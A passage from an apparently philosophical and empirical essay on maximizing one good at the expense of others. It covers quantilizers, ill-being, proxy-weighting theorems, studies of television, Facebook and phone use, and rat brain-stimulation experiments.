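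Even if Actual Balance holds, a person can avoid the loss by stopping early. Neth describes a strategy called "chill optimization", in which a person chooses the best target they can think of, pursues it until their life as a whole starts to get worse, then stops and looks for a better one.

The person who starts with 3 each of happiness and beauty has some unused resources. She can raise happiness to about 3.58 before beauty has to fall, which brings her total to 6.58, very close to the best possible. If she raises happiness any further, her total falls. She doesn't need to know any of these numbers, only whether her life is getting better or worse.

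That can be difficult to tell. Joan's friends might go on inviting her for months after she starts neglecting them, so the damage would appear late. They might also drift away because they have had children, and she could wrongly blame her pursuit of pleasure. If a person starts with no unused resources, her first step may already make things worse.

Cross and colleagues favour another way to limit maximization, the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top fraction of its options instead of taking the very best. Suppose a quantilizer picks from the happiest tenth of the attainable states in the example. On average it gets about 3.8 of happiness and 1.2 of beauty, a total of about 5.0. Compared with picking the happiest state, it loses less than half a point of happiness and keeps over a point more beauty.

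### How low each good can go

The person who started with 2 of each gained only because beauty couldn't go below 0. She would break even if it fell to about −0.26 and lose if it fell further. So it matters a great deal whether the worst level of a good is having none of it or something worse.

In *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, Woodard uses two examples to distinguish missing out on a good from suffering a bad. Ash loves chocolate, but one day something is wrong with his sense of taste and he gets no pleasure from it, so he misses out on a good. Laila breaks her arm, and her pain is a bad. The test is to imagine replacing each experience with something neutral. This would improve Laila's life but not Ash's, because his experience of the chocolate is already neutral.

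A bad doesn't have to make a life bad overall, and Laila may still have a good day. The philosopher Wayne Sumner, whom Woodard quotes, holds that missing goods alone can't bring the value of a life below zero. This assumes that merely being alive isn't bad in itself. If Sumner is right, losing friends could make Joan's life much worse, but it couldn't bring the value of her life below zero unless it also brought something bad.

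The scale for **pleasure** clearly extends below zero. Someone who maximizes achievement might train through an injury and go from having little pleasure to being in pain. Freud made this kind of trade when he refused painkillers. The negative side also includes more than pain, since, as Heathwood (2022) points out in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, nausea, dizziness and an itch you can't scratch are usually unpleasant without being painful.

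Pain may also count for more than pleasure. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, argues that a pain is worse for a person than an equally intense pleasure is good. *Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* proposes that this is because pain motivates us to pursue certain ends while distracting us from pursuing them. Woodard is less sure that we can make the comparison. Woodard considers adding to a life half an hour in a warm bath and half an hour of being cold, with the pleasure and the discomfort equally intense. Woodard can't say confidently whether this would make the life better or worse, and suspects that judging them equally intense may already involve judging how much they matter.

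**Knowledge** is a harder case. Shelly Kagan's *An Introduction to Ill-Being* (2014) asks what its opposite is, and the natural answer is ignorance. But ignorance is probably just the absence of knowledge, so it can take us no lower than zero. As Heathwood notes, there are infinitely many truths that even the most knowledgeable person will never know. If not knowing each one were a bad, every life would be infinitely bad.

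False belief might make life worse, not just deprive it of a good. Mathison reports Kagan's view that the worst case is believing something false despite evidence against it, and that this is bad for the believer. Kauppinen (2022), in *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason*, holds that lacking understanding is only the absence of a good, while some failures, such as a false sense of understanding, are bad in themselves. Kauppinen's example is children whom a cult has taught a severely distorted picture of the world. Other objective-list theorists think false beliefs are bad only because of their effects or because they hinder knowledge.

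What a false belief is about may matter too. Mathison describes Thomas Hurka's view that false beliefs about one's own life and surroundings are bad, but that Aristotle's mistaken physics wasn't, especially if he had good reasons for it. On this view, how far someone's knowledge can fall depends on how she pursues pleasure. Skipping lectures to go dancing leaves her ignorant at worst, while plugging into the experience machine makes her wrong about nearly everything around her, which puts her below zero on knowledge.

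For **desire satisfaction**, whether life gets worse depends on how we count a frustrated desire. If Joan's three desires, with strengths of 8, 6 and 2, were all frustrated, Parfit's formula would give her −16. Kagan objects that someone who doesn't get what she wants has only missed an improvement, which would make Joan's score 0.

Heathwood replies by comparing two cases in which it isn't sunny. In the first you don't care, and in the second you want it to be sunny. The second seems worse for you, so it must contain something bad and not just lack something good. Heathwood tentatively concludes that the bad thing is getting something you are averse to, rather than the frustrated desire itself. If so, how far Joan's well-being falls when she loses her friends depends on whether she hates being alone or would merely have liked some company.

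**Autonomy**, or running one's own life, probably goes no lower than zero. Mathison considers the hero of the film *The Truman Show*, who is happy although other people secretly control almost everything around him. His life lacks something, but it still seems worth living. Mathison admits this doesn't settle the matter, because Truman's happiness could be outweighing a small bad.

**Achievement** may go lower, since both Mathison and Bradford, in *Failure*, treat some kinds of failure as bad and not just as a lack of success. But a person has to attempt something to fail at it. If Joan gives up painting for easier pleasures, she will have no new achievements or failed exhibitions.

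Similarly, someone who neglects **friendship** usually ends up with fewer friends, not with enemies. She may be lonely, but loneliness is unpleasant, so someone who successfully maximizes pleasure would avoid it.

Neglect alone seems to reduce most goods to zero at worst. For a good to fall below zero, a person usually has to do something more, such as deceive herself or work despite pain, and a maximizer has a reason to do this only if it increases the good she is maximizing. The trade-offs are probably most severe when suffering or false belief itself helps increase that good.

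### Including every good but weighing them wrongly

Joan could try to avoid this by putting every welfare good in her target. She might still get the weights wrong, with results like the examples in the previous section. Cross and colleagues work out how bad the result can be.

They call a target a *tradeoff proxy* if it depends on all the goods that matter and always rises when one of them rises and none falls. It can be any continuous function of this kind, not just a weighted sum. They prove that, when the set of feasible states is bounded, some tradeoff proxy is η-catastrophic (sure to eventually bring overall value to η or lower) if and only if some point on the frontier has an overall value of η or less.

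One direction of the proof is short. From any state below the frontier, we can raise one good without lowering another, which also raises any tradeoff proxy. Such a proxy can therefore reach its maximum only on the frontier, so maximizing it can't lead to a state worse than the frontier's worst point.

Conversely, for any point on the frontier, we can build a target that is highest there. We draw a curve that touches the set of feasible states only at that point, and make the target constant along it. Every other feasible state is then on the side of the curve where the target is lower. This works for every point on the frontier, including the worst one.

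In the example of happiness and beauty, the worst points on the frontier are its two ends, each with a total of about 4.25. A state with neither good is possible and has a total of 0, but no target that includes both goods would lead there. Including both therefore protects the person to some extent. If she starts with 2 of each, she will end up better off even with the worst possible weights.

The person who starts with 3 each of happiness and beauty can still end up worse off. Suppose she maximizes *w* times happiness plus beauty, when the correct value of *w* is 1.

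| Weight on happiness (*w*) | Final happiness | Final beauty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

She ends up better off if she gives happiness less than four times its proper weight, and worse off if she gives it more. At nineteen times, the result is about the same as if she had left beauty out.

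The mistake needn't involve any error about the facts. In Cross and colleagues' restaurant example, the AI manager has accurate figures for both meals served and customer satisfaction. Suppose it has three options (the figures are invented):

- 40 meals with satisfaction at 9
- 70 meals with satisfaction at 6
- 100 meals with satisfaction at 0

The owner thinks a point of satisfaction is worth 20 meals, so the three options are worth 220, 190 and 100 meals to the owner. The manager's target counts a point as only 4 meals, so the same options score 76, 94 and 100. A manager who maximizes the target therefore chooses the third option, which is the worst for the owner.

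Too much concern for balance can have the same effect. Suppose someone can have 10 of knowledge and no friendship, 10 of friendship and no knowledge, or 4 of each, and the value of her life is the sum of the two. The balanced life is then the worst of the three, with a total of 8 rather than 10. But if her target depends mostly on whichever good is lower, and only slightly on the sum, she will choose the balanced life.

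Here the worst point on the frontier is also the worst attainable state of all. Cross and colleagues prove that this can happen only if some state differs from every other by having more of one good and less of another. They consider this possible but not very natural. A person can usually waste some of her time or money, and so end up with less of one good and no more of any other. If instead one state had the most of every good, it would maximize every tradeoff proxy, and wrong weights would do no harm.

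The theorem is only about which targets exist. To work out how likely the harmful ones are, we would need a probability for each target a person or a training process might end up with. Cross and colleagues suggest that simpler targets might be more probable, since machine-learning systems seem biased towards simple functions. But how simple a target is depends on the language we use to describe it, so this assumption alone doesn't give us the probabilities. It is more useful for Joan to ask how far wrong her weights could be. If her choices resemble the example, counting pleasure for twice what it is worth would do her little harm, and she would have to be wrong by a factor of nineteen to lose the other good entirely.

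## What television and social media take time from

Time is the one budget that nobody can enlarge. If Joan starts watching television for an extra hour each evening, her other activities have to shrink by an hour in total. Writing Δ for the change in how long she spends on something each day,

$$\Delta_{\text{screen}} + \Delta_{\text{friends}} + \Delta_{\text{sleep}} + \Delta_{\text{work}} + \Delta_{\text{everything else}} = 0.$$

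Anyone who spends an hour watching television has less time for other things, but that doesn't show that television is bad for friendship. The hour might come from time with friends, sleep or listening to the radio, and we can only find out which by measuring. Viewers can also save some time by doing something else while they watch, such as cooking. But *Does watching TV make us happy?* (Frey, Benesch and Stutzer, 2006) cites time-use research in which people did nothing else for almost 70% of the time they spent watching.

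According to the *displacement* view, screens take time from valuable activities quite unlike screen use, such as seeing friends, playing sport and sleeping. In *Television and the Child* (1958), the psychologist Hilde Himmelweit and colleagues proposed instead that a new medium mostly replaces whatever served the same purpose before. Television would then take time from radio, comics and the cinema, and little from Joan's friendships. Both views could be partly right, since an hour of screen time can replace parts of several activities.

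### A town that got television late

Most of North America had television by the 1960s, but one Canadian town still had no reception in 1973. McMillen's comic *The Town Without Television, Part 1* describes it as the last major town on the continent without a signal. Researchers arrived just before broadcasts began. They called the town Notel and compared it with Unitel, a town with one channel, and Multitel, a town with four. They took measurements in all three towns in 1973 and again two years later. Tannis MacBeth Williams edited the book of results, *The Impact of Television* (1986).

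Before television, people in Notel went to a wider range of clubs, sports and community events than people in either of the other towns. After two years with television, they went to significantly fewer than before. Notel's children had also been better at thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects, a common test of creativity, but lost this advantage.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that television replaces only similar activities, because a club meeting isn't much like a television programme. If "similar" is broad enough to cover both because each fills an evening, the view no longer gives Joan any reason to think her friendships are safe.

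But only one town gained television, so some other change in Notel between 1973 and 1975 could have caused the decline. The findings about children may not generalize either. Gentzkow and Shapiro found no evidence that childhood exposure to television in the United States reduced how much schooling people completed or how much they later earned.

National figures for the United States suggest a milder loss. Frey and colleagues report that adults' leisure time grew by 6.2 hours a week between 1965 and 1995, while their television viewing grew by 6 hours. So on average, the time left for other leisure hardly changed. Time with friends could have stayed the same, but without television, some people would probably have spent part of those six hours with friends.

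### Watching more than we enjoy

Frey and colleagues compared television viewing with life satisfaction in a 2002–03 survey of 42,021 people in 22 European countries. People who watched for more than two and a half hours a day rated their satisfaction 0.18 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people who watched for less than half an hour, after adjustment for income, age, education, marital status and other factors. That difference is about a third of the satisfaction gap between married people and people who have never married and have no partner.

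Unhappiness may lead people to watch more television, as Frey and colleagues acknowledge. To look for evidence on this, they separated out people with a lot of control over their working hours. These people could do paid work instead of watching, so they give up more by watching. Among them, watching for more than half an hour went with 0.33 to 0.38 points less satisfaction. Among people with less control over their hours, the difference was 0.04 to 0.14 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Frey and colleagues find it hard to see why unhappiness would lead people to watch more television only if their time is valuable.

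I think a lack of work could explain both the low satisfaction and the television watching. A self-employed builder with no customers, for example, has flexible hours, reason to be unhappy and time to watch. Satisfaction was also about as low among people with flexible hours who watched for one hour as among those who watched for three. That is odd if the harm came from lost time, because three hours should do more harm than one.

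People's opinions of television are better evidence that they watch more than they enjoy. When a 1975 survey asked Americans to rate activities from 0 to 10, television got 5.9, below the average of 6.8 for all activities. By 1995, its rating had fallen to 4.8. In a study of 900 Texan women, television ranked about halfway down the list of activities for how good they felt at the time, but they still spent 2.2 hours a day on it. Americans also say television is the first thing they would give up if they needed more time. But they rate last night's programmes more highly than television in general, so some of the low scores may come from embarrassment.

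Frey and colleagues think the explanation is a problem of self-control. Television offers something pleasant at the press of a button, and most of its costs come later. Economists often model this by giving everything in the future a lower weight, *β*, than the present:

$$\text{value} = \text{enjoyment now} + \beta \times \text{enjoyment later}.$$

Suppose an evening of television gives Joan 5 points of enjoyment that night and nothing afterwards. Going out with a friend gives her 3 points that night, after subtracting the bother of getting there, and 4 more over the next few months because they have become closer. Let *β*, the weight she gives to future points, be 0.4. On Monday, when she is planning her Friday, all the points are in the future. Television is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 and going out is worth 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, so she plans to go out. On Friday evening, television is worth 5 and going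 out is worth 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6, so she stays in.

If this happens every Friday, Joan gets both less friendship and less enjoyment than she could have had. It would also explain why some people lock the television in a cupboard or put an uncomfortable chair in front of it, which they would have no reason to do if they already watched the amount they thought best.

### Engagement as a target

Long hours in front of a screen may be a case of maximizing *engagement*, the time and attention that people give to a service, even though they look like a case of maximizing pleasure. Companies that sell advertising have a reason to maximize engagement, since people who stay longer see more advertisements.

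If a company maximizes the minutes Joan spends on its app, its goal omits her pleasure as well as her friendships and sleep. The company needs her to enjoy the app just enough to keep using it. If it can keep her there another way, such as by starting a video before she has decided whether to watch it, her pleasure can fall while her time on the app rises.

A simple example shows how the two targets come apart. Suppose Joan has four free hours, spends *x* of them on her phone and the rest with friends, and gets diminishing returns from both. Let her total pleasure be

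$$P = 4\sqrt{x} + 6\sqrt{4 - x}.$$

| Hours on the phone | Hours with friends | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.0 |

Pleasure is highest at about 1.2 hours on the phone, while engagement is highest at four hours. If Joan cuts down from three hours to two, she gets more pleasure and more time with friends. Below 1.2 hours, cutting down further gives her more time with friends but less pleasure.

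If people who cut down on television or social media become happier and see more of their friends, they were inside the frontier for those two goods, like Joan at three hours. If they see more of their friends but become less happy, pleasure and friendship were competing.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Several experiments have tested this. The first large one was *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow. It took place before the 2018 midterm elections in the United States, with people who were willing to leave Facebook for four weeks for less than $102. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), by Allcott, Gentzkow and a larger team, reports the results of two experiments run before the 2020 election. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*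 (2025), Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues had people block all internet access on their phones, though participants could still make calls, send texts and use a computer.

| What people gave up | Participants | For how long | Where the time went | Improvement in mood or well-being, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | About 1,700 | 4 weeks | Friends and family, and television alone | 0.09 |
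| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | 6 weeks, against 1 week for the control group | About three-quarters to other apps | 0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | 6 weeks, against 1 week for the control group | Other apps | 0.041 |
| Mobile internet | 467 | 2 weeks | Socializing, exercise, nature, hobbies and books | 0.33 |

In the 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People said they spent more time with friends and family, and they were slightly happier. We would expect this if they had been inside the frontier, where one part of well-being can improve without another getting worse.

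But they also said they watched more television alone, and their knowledge of the news fell by about 0.19 standard deviations. If knowledge of current events is a welfare good, they gained in two goods and lost in a third. They could probably have kept up with the news by spending ten minutes of the freed hour on it, so the loss doesn't put them back on the frontier. It does show that they were getting something besides pleasure from Facebook.

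The 2020 experiments have much better data on where the time went, because about a quarter of participants let the researchers track their phones. People who left Facebook used its app for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram used it for 20 fewer minutes a day, and their total time on apps didn't detectably change. Most of the time Facebook and Instagram had taken came from other apps and went back to them, which fits Himmelweit's view well.

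Displacement can't explain much of the improvement in mood, because people who left Instagram didn't spend more time away from their phones. If they felt better, it probably wasn't because they saw more of their friends. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the effects come mostly from what these apps are like to use, compared with other apps. The earlier experiment had found a larger shift to offline activities, but it relied on people's own reports of how they spent their time.

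The improvements are small. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of mood to about the 52nd, around a fifth of the effect of an average psychological intervention. The Instagram result is also uncertain because it loses statistical significance after adjusting for the many other outcomes the team tested. The effect seemed larger for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.11 standard deviations, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

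Reason (2025) took the results as little evidence that social media hurts its users, and pointed out that eight of the 27 authors worked for Meta, which owns both apps. The academics on the team had the final say over the analysis and the text. The small effects give little support to the idea that Facebook makes people miserable. They are also surprising if people use it because they enjoy it, since losing something they enjoy for most of an hour a day should make them at least a little less happy.

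Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part, and all of them were willing to leave for $25 a week. Someone who depends on Facebook for most of her social life would probably have asked for more, so the experiments may have missed the people who would lose the most by leaving.

### Blocking the internet on phones

Castelo and colleagues found much larger effects. Daily screen time fell from 314 minutes to 161 in the group that blocked the internet first, and hardly changed in the group waiting to start. After two weeks, self-rated well-being rose by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale in the first group and by 0.09 in the waiting group. The waiting group then blocked the internet too, and improved by a similar amount to the first group.

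People reported spending more time on offline activities and less on news, television and videos. They felt more connected to others and slept slightly more. Their time on calls and messages didn't change. So phone use had apparently been displacing several good things at once.

Castelo and colleagues say that the effect of leaving Facebook is only 20% as large as theirs, but this comparison is a little unfair because the two effects are calculated differently. Their figure of 0.45 is the average change from before to after, divided by how much that change varied between people. The Facebook figure of 0.09 is the difference between people who left and people who didn't, divided by how much well-being varied between people. A fairer comparison uses people's replies to text messages asking how they felt at that moment. During the first two weeks, people without mobile internet averaged 6.62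 out of 10 and people who still had it averaged 6.02, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations, which is still several times larger than the Facebook effect.

There are other reasons to expect the true effect to be smaller:

- **Motivation.** 83% of participants were fairly or very motivated to use their phones less before the experiment began. People who are content with their phones might gain less.
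- **Expectations.** Participants knew that the study was about phones and well-being, and could guess what the researchers hoped to find. Their performance on a test of sustained attention also improved, which is harder to put down to wishful thinking, but that doesn't show that their reports of happiness were accurate.
- **Dropping out.** Only 313 of the 467 completed all three surveys, and those who did had better mental health at the start.

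The expectation problem is less serious in the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments, because the control group also left for a week. Everyone therefore thought of themselves as taking part in a study about leaving social media. This may be one reason the effects were smaller.

Only about a quarter of Castelo and colleagues' participants kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days, even though most wanted to use their phones less. As the model of self-control predicts, they wanted on Monday to be without the internet on Friday, but wanted it back when Friday came. The average effects include everyone who completed the surveys, whether or not they kept the block on, so even a partial block seems to have helped.

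### Does screen time come out of sleep?

Sleep is a good place to look for displacement, because most people who use a phone in bed would otherwise be asleep or trying to be. Hjetland, Skogen and colleagues (2025), in *How and when screens are used*, surveyed about 45,000 Norwegian students. Among those who used screens in bed, each extra hour went with 24 minutes less sleep and 59% higher odds of insomnia symptoms. (Higher odds aren't the same as a higher chance. For a student with the average chance of 34%, this is an increase to about 45%.)

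Displacement is only one way screens could affect sleep. The light might delay the body clock, notifications might wake people up, or exciting content might leave them too alert to fall asleep, which researchers call *arousal*. Hjetland and colleagues reasoned that if arousal were important, an hour on social media should have a different effect from an hour of other activities. They found no such difference and took this as support for displacement. They also cite a study in which screen use in bed made young adolescents try to sleep later, but did not make them take longer to fall asleep once they tried.

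The argument is weaker against the possibility that people use screens because they can't sleep. Someone lying awake at two in the morning may watch a series or scroll through social media, and either way more screen use will go with less sleep. Students who didn't use screens in bed slept no longer than those who did, about 7.6 hours on average. This would be surprising if screens were the main cause of short sleep, though some students may have stopped using them in bed because they were already sleeping badly.

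Broadband gives better evidence about cause and effect. In *Broadband internet, digital temptations, and sleep*, Billari, Giuntella and Stella (2018) used the fact that some German homes could get a fast connection earlier than others because of differences in the old telephone network. If the homes with suitable lines didn't differ in other ways that affect sleep, any difference in sleep should be due to the internet. According to Bocconi University's *Broadband internet causes sleep deprivation*, people with fast internet slept 25 minutes less and were less satisfied with their sleep.

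The effect came mainly from people with work or family commitments, as displacement predicts. Someone who stays up an hour late can make up the hour in the morning if she has nothing to get up for, but not if she has a shift at seven. Surveys of students show a similar pattern. In *Two surveys separated by almost a decade reveal the inexorable decline*, French middle-school pupils who used screens before bed slept about 45 to 55 minutes less than other pupils on school nights, but only about 25 to 37 minutes less when they had no school the next day. *Patterns of screen use and their association with sleep among medical students* found that more screen time went with a later bedtime in every group of students, but with shorter sleep only in some.

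### How much should people cut down?

In the example of Joan's four free hours, cutting her phone use from three hours to one made her happier, but giving up her phone completely would have left her less happy than she was at three hours. There is some evidence that real people also do better by cutting down than by quitting. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* (2024) describes a German experiment in which some people gave up their smartphones for a week and others used them for an hour less each day. Both groups became more satisfied with their lives and less depressed and anxious than people who changed nothing. Four months later, the benefits were larger and more stable for those who had only cut down. The researchers relied on people's own estimates of their phone use, which are often inaccurate.

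In *Engaging in physical activity instead of (over)using the smartphone*, using a phone for an hour less each day for two weeks improved mental health more than adding half an hour of exercise. In the longer term, doing both was mostly about as good as only cutting phone use. As with Instagram, some of the benefit seems to come from what people stop doing, so they may not need to replace the hour with anything especially worthwhile.

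I think many heavy users are inside the frontier, at least for pleasure, friendship and sleep. They could have more of all three by using their phones less. If so, their long hours result from habit, poor self-control or a company's success in maximizing engagement, and aren't an example of pleasure driving out other goods.

This is only true on average, and some people may be worse off. In Castelo and colleagues' experiment, 75% of the first group had higher well-being after two weeks without mobile internet, but so did 47% of the people who were still waiting to start. The block therefore seems to have caused the improvement for only a minority, and it probably made some people worse off. When Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow interviewed people in the 2018 experiment, some described Facebook as a lifeline for those who would otherwise be isolated. A housebound person who talks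 to her friends online can't go to a choir instead, so less time on Facebook may mean less pleasure and less friendship for her.

How much a person gains by leaving social media also depends on whether their friends leave too. If Joan leaves Facebook by herself and her choir arranges its evenings out there, she will miss some of them. If the whole choir left, they would find another way to arrange their evenings, and she might see more of the other members than she does now. Most of the people in the experiments left while their friends stayed, so the results could underestimate what a group would gain by leaving together.

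## Brain stimulation and the neglect of food, water and safety

Since the 1950s, experimenters have let rats press a lever to send small electric currents into their own brains. Some rats have kept pressing instead of eating during the only half-hour of the day when food was available. This looks like the purest case of one good displacing the others, because the current seems to supply pleasure without any of the things that usually bring it. How strong an example it is depends on why the rats stop eating and whether the current gives them any pleasure.

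### A misplaced electrode

The discovery was partly an accident. In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds went to Montreal, where a graduate student, Peter Milner, taught him to implant electrodes in rats. They meant to stimulate the midbrain. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), Olds was new to the surgery, and the electrode in his first rat ended up much too far forward.

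Olds put this rat on a table top and briefly switched the current on whenever the rat was in a particular spot. The rat kept going back there. When he chose a different spot, the rat came to prefer that one. He and Milner then tested more rats in a box with a lever that switched on the current, and published the results in 1954.

In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), each rat had a pair of fine wires in its brain, insulated except at the tips. Stepping on a pedal sent a weak current through the wires for at most half a second, and the rat had to let go and press again to get more. When the pedal did nothing, rats still pressed it about 25 times in their first hour, because it was in front of the only opening in the box, but after that they pressed it about five times an hour or less. This low rate made it easy to tell when the current was rewarding. How often rats pressed depended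 heavily on where the electrode was.

| Position of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| No current, after the first hour | About 5 or fewer |
| Front of the forebrain | About 200 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, just in front of the hypothalamus | Up to about 3,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | Often about 5,000 |
| Part of the midbrain | Up to 7,000 |

(The hypothalamus is a small region deep in the brain that helps to control hunger, thirst and body temperature.)

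Olds found that rats learned where to get the current and ran to it. Some of his colleagues had suspected that the current only excited the rats, so that they hit a large pedal in a small box by chance. Others thought each shock might leave something like an itch, which the next one relieved. To test these explanations, Olds put hungry rats in a maze with the pedal at the far end. On the first run of each day, they had gone without current since the day before, so there was no itch to relieve. They still got faster on that run, taking more than 100 seconds on the first day and about 50, 30 and 12 on the next three days.

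One rat pressed for brain stimulation more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. But rats with electrodes in the forebrain seemed to get enough. One of them pressed 1,000 times when it had only an hour a day, and about the same number of times when it had the whole day.

### Current or dinner

Olds measured how much pain a rat would endure to reach the current. The rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, but then had to cross a metal grid to another lever for three more. The grid shocked its feet, and Olds strengthened the shock until the rat stopped crossing. Well-fed rats endured much stronger shocks for the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal. In 1958 Olds judged the drive for stimulation to be at least twice as strong as that hunger in some cases. His later article, *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*,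 reports that rats tolerated four times as much shock for the current as hungry rats did for food.

This shows that rats will accept pain for stimulation, but not that they will give up something they need to survive. In *Effects of the Availability of Rewarding Septal and Hypothalamic Stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) tested that by giving rats one hour a day to press for either food or stimulation. Six of the ten rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus didn't eat enough to keep their weight. All four rats with electrodes in the septal area, which is further forward, kept theirs. Olds describes a similar experiment in which rats had 45 minutes a day, just long enough to eat a sufficient meal, and would have starved if the experimenter hadn't intervened.

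Spies (1965), in *Food versus Intracranial Self-Stimulation Reinforcement in Food Deprived Rats*, had rats choose between food and electrical stimulation of their own brains. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus chose the stimulation even after long periods without food, while those with electrodes elsewhere showed no such preference. Valenstein and Beer (1962), in *Reinforcing Brain Stimulation in Competition with Water Reward and Shock Avoidance*, had rats choose between stimulation and water, and between stimulation and avoiding a shock. They found that thirsty rats neglected the water.

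Spies thought the current might activate the part of the brain that registers food coming in. If so, the rats ignored their meal because they no longer felt hungry, rather than because they preferred the stimulation to food.

There was already some evidence against this. Olds had found that current in the outer part of the hypothalamus usually made rats eat more, and that rats pressed fastest for current in the same places. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reported that every rat that ate in response to the current also pressed for it at a high rate. A current that makes a rat eat is unlikely to remove its hunger. But these experiments didn't test this directly, because the rats weren't starving themselves.

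### The same eight rats

Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, provided a way to test whether the current removes rats' hunger or rats simply prefer it to food. If they prefer it to food, they should probably prefer it to water too, whereas if it removes hunger, there is no particular reason for it to make them neglect water.

The experiment used 16 rats that would press a lever for current. For the first part, the rats could drink only in a 30-minute session each day, by pressing a second lever on the opposite wall. Once they were pressing steadily for water, Rossi and Stutz took them through three stages:

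1. For four days, both levers worked. A tape recorder stored the exact timing of each rat's stimulation.
2. Only the water lever worked, until the rats were drinking steadily again.
3. For four more days, only the water lever worked, but the researchers played the tapes back. Each rat received its own earlier pattern of stimulation without having to press for it.

The rats then had two weeks of unlimited food and water before going through the same stages with food pellets instead of water.

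Rossi and Stutz classed a rat as depriving itself if, on all four days with both levers, it pressed for water less than half as often as before, with no sign of recovery. Eight of the 16 rats met this test and almost completely stopped drinking, while the rest drank at a steady rate. When food replaced water, the same eight rats neglected it and the others kept eating. If neglecting food were unrelated to neglecting water, the chance of such a perfect match would be 1 in 12,870.

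The tapes give the better evidence about hunger. Playing back the current didn't significantly reduce pressing for food or water in either group. If the current removed hunger or thirst, it should have done so whether or not the rat had pressed for it. The only significant change was that the rats that had neglected food now pressed for it more than in the second stage, probably because they had lost so much weight and were still recovering. With eight rats in each group, a small loss of appetite could have gone unnoticed, but the rats that neglected food had almost stopped eating when they had to press for the current.

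There was no sign that the electrodes were acting on hunger or thirst. When Rossi and Stutz left the current on for 30 seconds at a time with food, water and wooden blocks nearby, no rat ate, drank or gnawed in response. Current at one point in the hypothalamus can affect several drives, so a single electrode could perhaps suppress both hunger and thirst. That would explain why the same eight rats neglected both food and water, but not the results with the tapes.

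The rats were most likely hungry and thirsty but preferred the current. They neglected food and water because their time was fixed, as can happen with television, and a rat can't press one lever while it is eating at the other end of the box. The eight rats that deprived themselves had also pressed for the current significantly faster than the others before they had to choose, as we would expect if a stronger reward takes up more of the session.

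### What makes a rat stop eating

These results are easy to exaggerate. Half of Rossi and Stutz's rats kept eating, as did eight of Routtenberg and Lindy's fourteen. Several features of the experiments also made neglect more likely.

One possible explanation for why only some rats deprived themselves is the position of the electrode. Seven of the eight that did had it in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that passes through the hypothalamus, and the eighth had it in a midbrain area where those fibres come together. None of the other eight rats had an electrode in the bundle. Rossi and Stutz think current is more rewarding there because it reaches more fibres. They admit that they can't separate the effect of the electrode's position from that of how rewarding the current was, since the rats with the best-placed electrodes also found the current most rewarding.

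Short sessions probably matter even more. A rule from animal psychology, the *matching law*, shows how. Shizgal, in *On the neural computation of utility*, explains that animals often divide their time between two rewards in proportion to what each one pays, where the payoff is roughly the strength of the reward multiplied by how often it comes. If *V*<sub>S</sub> and *V*<sub>F</sub> are the payoffs from stimulation and food, the share of time that goes to food is

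$$\frac{V_F}{V_S + V_F}.$$

Suppose a rat needs half an hour a day to eat enough, finds stimulation nine times as rewarding as food, and divides its time in that proportion (the figures are invented). It then spends a tenth of its time on food. If both levers work for only 30 minutes a day, it eats for 3 minutes and slowly starves. If they work for the 12 hours a day that it is awake, it eats for 72 minutes, more than twice as long as it needs to, even though its preference hasn't changed.

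The law is only a rough guide here, because it was designed for rewards that come at unpredictable times and it fails when an animal can't get food anywhere else. But direct evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Food versus Intracranial Self-Stimulation*, Frank, Pritchard and Stutz (1981) found that rats that had deprived themselves of food when access was limited didn't do so when access was continuous.

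The current also took only one press each time. When more presses are required, rats work much less for stimulation. But they press more for food if it is available only in the test box, so they keep eating about as much as before. Shizgal cites an experiment by Hursh and Natelson (1981) that found this difference. So a rat that gives up food for current at one press might not do so if the current took fifty presses.

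Shizgal describes two experiments in which thirsty rats chose between brain stimulation and water. They preferred the stimulation if they had received some free just beforehand, but otherwise they preferred the water. A rat that presses a lever for stimulation receives more with every press, so its pressing may partly sustain itself.

Hunger can make both food and the current more attractive to a rat, so it may not protect a starving rat. In Olds's experiments, one rat pressed three times as often when hungry as when full at one level of current, but the difference disappeared at other levels. *Chronic food restriction enhances dopamine mediated reinforcement* (Gnazzo, Mourra and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar effect with *optogenetics*, a method that makes chosen nerve cells respond to light. Mice pressed a lever to activate cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved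 in reward, and those on restricted food learned to press sooner than those that could eat as much as they liked.

### Rats that chose sugar

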